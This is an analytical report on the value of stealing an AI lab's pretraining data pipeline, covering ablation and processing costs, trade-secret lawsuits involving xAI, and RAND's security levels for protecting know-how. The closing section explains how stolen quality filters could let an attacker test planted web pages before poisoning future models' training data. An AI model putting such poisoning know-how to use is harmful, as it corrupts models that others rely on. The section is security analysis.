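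The Transformer and the Chinchilla result are already public, so a thief doesn't need to steal them. Data methods therefore probably make up a larger share of what labs still keep secret than of all progress since about 2012. Their value at the frontier is less certain. The researchers who ran the data experiment suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because they have little capacity, while large models can absorb poorer text and lose more from repeating a heavily filtered corpus dozens of times. Beam's shift from three quality tiers to six as models grew fits that view, though the classifier still gave a large gain across the sizes Reflection AI tested.

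### Do small training runs give the right answer?

A lab chooses its settings using small training runs, so a thief would inherit any errors in those settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested how well small runs predict results on larger models in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (December 2025). They built 23 data recipes: ten mixtures of sources, six mixtures of better and worse web text, four versions of DataComp-LM's dataset with different repetition filters, and three existing corpora. They ranked the recipes using models of 70 to 125 million parameters, then compared those rankings with ones from models of up to 1 billion parameters, tuning the larger models' training settings separately for each recipe. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

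The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. At the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75, but it rose above 0.92 at rates 10 to 100 times lower. At the usual rate, a team that tested only the few top-ranked recipes on large models could end up with a loss more than 0.25 worse than the best recipe's, which is a very large gap.

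A simplified formula for one training step shows why the ranking can flip. The change in validation loss is approximately

$$\Delta \ell \approx -\eta\,a + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,c$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $a$ measures how well the training text pushes the model towards the validation text, and $c$ measures how much the step overshoots. With invented numbers, suppose recipe A has $a = 1.0$ and $c = 400$, and recipe B has $a = 0.9$ and $c = 100$. At a learning rate of 0.0003, A lowers the loss more (by 0.00028 against 0.00027). At 0.001, B does (0.00085 against 0.00080). Wang and colleagues found such a reversal in practice. DataComp-LM's dataset beat a more strictly cleaned version of itself at one common learning rate and lost to it at a slightly higher one.

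Li and colleagues, whose results mostly agreed between small and large models, also found that gains from better data were largely independent of training settings. But they used the same settings for every dataset at a given scale, and Wang's team objects to this because real developers tune the settings to the data. Wang's largest model, however, has 1 billion parameters, and no run repeats any text. Most of the runs used 20 tokens per parameter, while Beam used about 1,000 per active parameter and repeated much of its text. The low-learning-rate method therefore hasn't been shown to work under the conditions a thief would face.

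Reflection AI avoids part of the problem by testing each change at several model sizes and adjusting the learning rate to the model's size and the length of the run. But its learning rate formula doesn't depend on the dataset, so a recipe that needs an unusual learning rate could still look worse than it is.

According to Wang and colleagues, companies usually have one team choose the data and another tune the training settings to it. A thief who copied only the data team's repository would get a corpus recipe without the learning rates that suit it. He might also miss the interactions that Reflection AI looked for when it trained a larger model with many proposed changes combined. Knowing which changes had failed in combination would save him from repeating those runs.

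### The price of fresh ablations

Reflection AI trains each of its test models on the same number of tokens per active parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size. If Beam uses the same ratio, testing one change at 0.5, 1 and 2 billion parameters takes about 1% of the compute of the final run. Adding a test at 6 billion takes nearly another 7%.

A thief with different text or a different budget would have to reset at least the number of quality tiers, the repeat rates and the share of each source. Trying four values of each would take twelve tests, or about 12% of the final run's compute if the tests leave out the largest models. That is slightly more than the 10% the classifier might save over the whole mixture. But a developer with a public recipe would have to do the same tuning, and the thief could try fewer values because he would already have a good starting point.

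Tests for a smaller run cost much less. In DataComp-LM, training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28.8 billion tokens takes 240 H100 hours, so twelve such tests would take 2,880 H100 hours and cost about $5,800 at an assumed $2 per hour.

### Running the code over every crawl

Common Crawl's hundred or so snapshots would total about 9 petabytes if all were as large as the one from August 2026. Downloading them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take nearly three months. Storing them all would cost about $190,000 a month at an assumed $20 per terabyte, but a thief could discard each file after extracting the text.

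The table estimates the main processing costs from figures published by several teams. It assumes that an H100 costs $2 per hour, that a large server costs $5 per hour, and that BluBridge ran its parser test, which covered a tenth of a snapshot, on one such server.

| Step | Amount | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract text with Resiliparse | 100 snapshots | 7,000 server-hours | $35,000 |
| Extract text with Trafilatura | 100 snapshots | 47,000 server-hours | $235,000 |
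| Store compressed text for three months | 370 terabytes | | $22,000 |
| Run a quality classifier after rules and deduplication | 15 trillion tokens | 6,000 chip-hours | $12,000 |
| Run a quality classifier before either | 101 trillion tokens | 40,000 chip-hours | $80,000 |
| Transcribe PDFs | 3 trillion tokens | at least 90,000 chip-hours | at least $180,000 |

The total is about $70,000 with the cheaper choices and no PDFs, and over $500,000 with the more expensive choices and PDFs. Both totals leave out deduplication and staff. The PDF row uses the speed at which Hugging Face's small model rewrote web pages, but a model that reads page images would probably be slower. Even the higher total is small compared with a run like Beam's, which would cost $12 million or more at $4 per chip-hour. The exception is a pipeline that cleans each page with a language model, as ReScraper does, because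 that step alone would take millions of chip-hours at Beam's scale.

Fifty servers could do the faster extraction in about six days, so most of the delay would come from getting the code to run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a document pipeline that uses a central controller to divide work between clusters. The company found separate settings for each type of chip by testing them on its own machines. A thief with other hardware would have to adapt the controller and repeat those tests.

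### Who would gain most?

A small group would gain almost nothing from a stolen pipeline. A run at DataComp-LM's largest scale takes 7,300 H100 hours, or about $15,000. A saving of 26% is worth less than $4,000, and running the classifier over 15 trillion tokens would cost three times that. If the group scored only a sample of a public corpus, it would save perhaps $1,600 before the cost of any ablations. It could instead use DCLM-Baseline, which is free and needs no processing. At a pipeline cost of $70,000, the theft saves money only for training budgets above roughly $270,000 if the whole 26% applies, or $700,000 if the saving is 10%. A group that trained many models on the same corpus could spread the cost across them.

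A well-funded follower, such as a company with Beam's budget that still used 2024 public recipes, would gain the most relative to what it already has. The classifier would save it between $1.4 million and $6 million on one run, depending on how much of the mixture benefits. It could afford both the processing and the fresh ablations. The follower's staff would also learn from the lab's records which ideas to try first, and the time saved might be worth more than the compute the classifier saves. The gain would be smaller if the follower had already adopted newer public methods.

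A rival at the frontier presumably has a good classifier of its own, so the stolen one might bring an improvement of less than 5%. But its runs are much larger, and for a run with ten times Beam's compute, a 5% improvement is worth about $6 million to $8 million, more than the follower's best case. The rival also has the staff and chips to test the stolen ideas one by one and keep only those that work with its own data. It may well learn more from the other lab's failed experiments than from its code.

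### How fast the stolen code ages

The data experiment on Patel's site measured a 1.51-fold yearly gain. At that rate, public data methods would have improved 2.3-fold in the two years since DataComp-LM's classifier appeared, far more than a private lead of 1.35-fold. The rate includes gains from larger corpora and better extraction as well as better classifiers, and it comes from small models, so it doesn't prove that public classifiers have caught up. But it suggests that the private lead could disappear in less than a year if public recipes kept improving at that pace and the thief did no further work.

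Automation could shorten the time a stolen pipeline would save. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, notes that many past data improvements look like the kind of progress automated researchers could make by running ablations. If so, rivals could find a lab's filter settings themselves, limited mainly by chips. A thief could use the same tools to update the stolen pipeline, which favours thieves with a lot of compute.

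Curation also has a limit. Most of the corpora in that experiment are selections from the same Common Crawl, and the experiment's team describes this as using up a finite stock. Public and private filters should become more alike as both approach the best possible selection, so a stolen filter would lose its advantage even if the lab stopped improving its own.

The parts of a stolen pipeline would lose value at different speeds. Mixture weights would go out of date as soon as the thief's training budget grew. Classifier weights and labels would lose value as better judge models appeared, since anyone with a good prompt could use those models to produce better labels. A parser that recovers equations from old HTML would stay useful longer because the old snapshots don't change. Software that transcribes scanned books would also stay useful longer. Even these could lose value quickly if a public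 project released something as good.

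## Have data pipelines been stolen, and how are they protected?

The best-known cases of stolen AI know-how involve employees who took company files when they left. These cases mostly concern source code, chips and data centres, so they provide little evidence about the theft of data pipelines.

### What the known cases involved

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's trade secrets. The files he took described Google's AI chips and computing infrastructure. They could help a rival build a cluster for training models, but not decide what text to train on.

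The cases closest to data pipeline theft involve xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of breaching his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets and committing fraud (*Complaint*, 2025). xAI also sued OpenAI, because eight xAI engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession.

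xAI expanded its suit against OpenAI in October 2025. Tishler (2025), in *XAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, describes what three of the former employees allegedly took.

| Former employee | Material allegedly taken | Likely data-pipeline content |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li | All of Grok's source code | Possibly the code that prepares training text |
| Jimmy Fraiture | Code for xAI's infrastructure and for running finished models | Little or none |
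| A senior finance executive | A plan for expanding xAI's data centres | None |

xAI also had to list the secrets it wanted to protect. In Tishler's summary these include Grok's architecture, its training processes, its tokenization methods (how it converts text into tokens), the design of its computing clusters and its suppliers' prices. The summary mentions no datasets, filters or classifiers. But if Li copied the whole code base, he may well have taken some data-processing code with it, depending on whether xAI kept that code in the same place.

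Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI asked for six months to investigate further, but Lin refused on the grounds that xAI should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

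xAI filed a new version in March, and Lin dismissed that one on 15 June without allowing another. Asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, she reasoned, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She also found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

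Neither ruling settled whether Li took the code. In the separate case against him, the court issued a temporary restraining order after finding that xAI would probably win its trade secret claim, according to Tishler.

Data contractors are another possible source of leaks, because labs send them instructions. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, a supplier of labelled data, had kept project files for Google, Meta and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open. The files were largely instructions for people who improve chatbots, which is done after pretraining. A lab that hired a contractor to pick out good and bad web pages would risk revealing more about its pretraining, since those examples would show which pages its quality classifier is meant to score highly.

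None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a pretraining data pipeline, but such a theft could easily stay hidden.

### Why a theft could go unseen

A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the lab may notice only if its logs record the copying. If it suspects a rival, it has to show that the rival misappropriated the secret, which under federal law means acquiring, disclosing or using it. In California, where many AI companies are based, it isn't enough to show that a new employee has a former employer's secret or will probably use it in a similar job, according to Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026). Some other states let a company sue on the grounds that an employee will inevitably use what they know.

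A later commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, explains how companies usually prove that a competitor used their trade secrets. If an employee takes a customer list to a competitor and the competitor starts calling those customers, the connection is obvious. When the software company Autodesk sued a competitor, ZWCAD, the court let the claim proceed because ZWCAD's products contained the same odd bugs as Autodesk's code.

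Another case involved WeRide, a self-driving car company whose former chief executive allegedly copied its code and founded a rival, AllRide. Ten weeks after the former employee's last day, AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities that WeRide's expert said it couldn't have developed on its own in that time. AllRide had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the car's roof, as WeRide's code required. The judge considered this enough for a preliminary injunction.

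Clues like these would probably not expose a stolen data pipeline. Reflection AI's 1.35-fold gain from its classifier equals about three months of general progress at the commonly cited rate, so a rival that improved by that much would not look suspicious. A stolen parser might garble a certain kind of table in a recognisable way, and a model trained on its output might reproduce the error, but these errors would be a tiny part of the corpus, and many developers use public parsers that share the same faults.

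According to the Mondaq commentary, theft is hard to prove partly because of the models themselves. It quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic admitting that developers don't fully understand how their models work, so it is hard to trace a model's ability back to a particular stolen file. For a data pipeline, the obstacle is getting access to the evidence. An expert who could read both companies' files would quickly spot a copied list of thresholds or an identical classifier, but a company usually can't demand its rival's files until its lawsuit has survived the first attempts to dismiss it. xAI's lawsuit did not survive them.

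Even then, a careful thief might leave no evidence. If he trained a new classifier on stolen labels, or wrote his own prompt after reading the lab's, none of his files would match the lab's. A lab that discovered a theft might also prefer not to disclose it, and would have little hope of winning in court against a foreign government.

### When a pipeline counts as a trade secret

A trade secret is information that a company keeps from its competitors and that is valuable because they don't have it. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, notes that almost any information can qualify, but specific instructions qualify more easily than general descriptions because a competitor can act on them directly. In his example, a new rule for filtering training data could be a trade secret, but the fact that a company filters its data could hardly be one.

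By this test, the parts of Beam's pipeline that Reflection AI withheld, such as its classifier weights and filter thresholds, would qualify most easily. The order of the stages and code's share of training no longer qualify, because the company has published them. MinHash and the filter rules that DeepMind released with Gopher are also public.

The company must also take reasonable measures to keep the information secret. According to Tishler, xAI told the court that it limited access to Grok's code to a small group, monitored unusual downloads and required multi-factor authentication for its cloud storage. Staff signed confidentiality agreements, and those who left had to certify that they had returned or deleted all confidential files. A pipeline can therefore keep its trade secret status even if many engineers work with it, as long as the company controls who has access and binds them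 to secrecy.

### xAI's case against California's disclosure law

xAI has also tried to protect its data know-how from AB 2013, the California law on training data summaries. A summary must cover twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists. Besides the sources, volume and dates mentioned earlier, they include any cleaning or processing and its purpose, and whether the developer uses synthetic data.

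xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 over the state's training data law. It argued that its training datasets and the way it uses them are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day it published a short summary of its training data, which it said gave away no secrets. The lawsuit's main argument was that the law takes xAI's property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose.

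Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, according to PPC Land (2026), but xAI had conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets and had argued only in general terms that the differences matter. It never claimed that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry".

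xAI came closer with its argument that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that this could succeed, but an injunction requires a likelihood. He decided only that xAI had not yet made its case, so it could try again with specific evidence.

In its appeal, xAI called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The Knight Institute, which works on free speech, argued in a brief that the public needs more information about how companies build AI systems (Knight Institute, 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*). The appeal judges heard the case on 18 November and seemed sceptical of xAI, citing recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had published no decision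 by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

The law probably poses little risk to a pipeline. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries, and even Reflection AI's far more detailed report on Beam leaves out the filters themselves. A list of sources is more sensitive, since a competitor that learned a data supplier's name could buy from it too.

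### RAND's plan for protecting know-how

In July 2026 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which it calls the first systematic roadmap for protecting the know-how behind AI models. The report defines algorithmic insights as techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include new methods of cleaning or curating data at scale, but not raw datasets or model weights. Under this definition, a lab's filter rules and mixture weights are insights, but its crawled pages and scanned books are not. A quality classifier is harder to classify because it is a small file of model weights that also embodies a method of curating data.

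RAND's earlier report, on model weights, recommended that a lab keep the weights on servers and never on laptops. Insights are harder to confine because the same training recipe can exist as code, as an internal document and in its developers' memories, and a thief needs only one of these. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that some insights are small enough to pass on in a conversation.

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model at once, while someone who steals a training method can apply it to several generations of models if he has the computing power, data and engineers. RAND warns that stealing insights could save an adversary years of work, though it doesn't estimate the effect of any particular theft.

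RAND proposes five security levels, each designed to stop a stronger attacker than the last. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and those RAND recommends for model weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Monitoring software on key devices |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices, sharing only with teams that need the research, exit procedures for departing staff |
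| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, no personal devices or removable storage, monitoring for unusual staff behaviour |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with state support, a year and up to $10 million | Production networks cut off from the internet, access only in pairs to the most sensitive material, limits on travel and remote work |
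| 5 | A thousand specialists with state support, several years and up to $1 billion | Isolated and shielded buildings, no remote work, nobody working in more than one top compartment |

The levels are based mainly on the judgement of twenty experts, supported by a review of published cases, not on tests against real attackers. The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels, the danger from insiders and the need for compartmentalisation. They disagreed about costly physical measures such as soundproofed rooms. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most from intelligence considered them essential against foreign governments.

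xAI's measures resemble those in RAND's second and third levels. If Li did take the whole code base, they failed against an insider, the kind of attacker that the third level should stop. RAND expects compartments to limit what any one employee can take, and at the fourth level it adds encryption between them so that even a planted spy could reach only one area.

### Code that many engineers must read and run

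Limiting each employee to part of a data pipeline is hard to reconcile with how teams work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that every additional employee with access increases the risk of a leak, but that research teams often need broad access to pretraining methods to improve them. Engineers have to read a parser to repair it, and researchers need the results of past ablations to decide what to try next.

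A lab could still divide much of the pipeline. The team that maintains the parser doesn't need the judge prompts or the mixture weights. The quality classifier could run as an internal service that returns a score for each page, so engineers could use it without a copy. One of RAND's measures for the third level is to bring sensitive material together only when a job needs it. For a pipeline, that could mean storing the thresholds and source shares apart from the main code and loading them when processing starts.

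These measures would protect the small files that are easiest to steal, but anyone who tests many proposed changes in combination, as Reflection AI does, would still need to know about all of them. RAND calls its rule against working in more than one top compartment particularly challenging for AI research, because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. Restricting the ablation records may also lead teams to repeat each other's failures.

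Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole code base could reveal material to employees who aren't allowed to see it. At the fourth level, they would ban code assistants that run outside the company's own systems.

How much protection a pipeline deserves depends partly on how quickly it becomes outdated. The buildings and vetted staff that RAND's fifth security level requires can take years to arrange, while the advantage from a particular classifier could disappear in less than a year. That level would be hard to justify for a classifier alone, but the case is stronger if a spy could stay in place and copy each new version.

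Labs' published safety frameworks put more emphasis on model weights than on data pipelines. The 2025 security commitments of Anthropic and Google DeepMind centred on preventing the theft of weights. This makes sense for a safety policy, because anyone who steals a dangerous model can use it immediately, whereas a data pipeline is dangerous only insofar as it helps someone train one. Protecting weights also partly protects code on the same systems, but not the copies on engineers' laptops. RAND considers it reasonable for a company to choose its fourth security level for weights and only its second for insights, if the company judges that attackers are more likely to target the weights.

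### Secrecy as a defence against data poisoning

Labs also have a safety reason to hide their filters. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker can plant text meant to teach future models false claims or harmful behaviour, which is known as data poisoning. The planted text has to get through the same filters as every other page, and most pages don't. An attacker with a copy of the filters could check in advance what will get through instead of guessing.

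Such an attacker could use a stolen pipeline without having chips or training a model. The estimates of saved compute therefore leave out part of the harm a theft could do.

It is unclear how much secrecy protects a corpus against poisoning. Developers build quality filters to remove junk, not to detect bad intentions, so a fluent, well-organised page could pass most of them whatever its purpose. Labs that rely on public rules and classifiers have little to hide. Secrecy can make poisoning harder, but a lab would still need other checks on what its corpus contains.

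Disclosing training sources can also help with defense. Hattingh argues that outsiders could use this information to judge how exposed a model is to poisoning. A summary like the one California requires would help them do so without revealing any filter thresholds. A lab that learned its filters had leaked could retrain its classifier, change its rules and filter its old pages again, but it would have no reason to do this if the theft went unnoticed.
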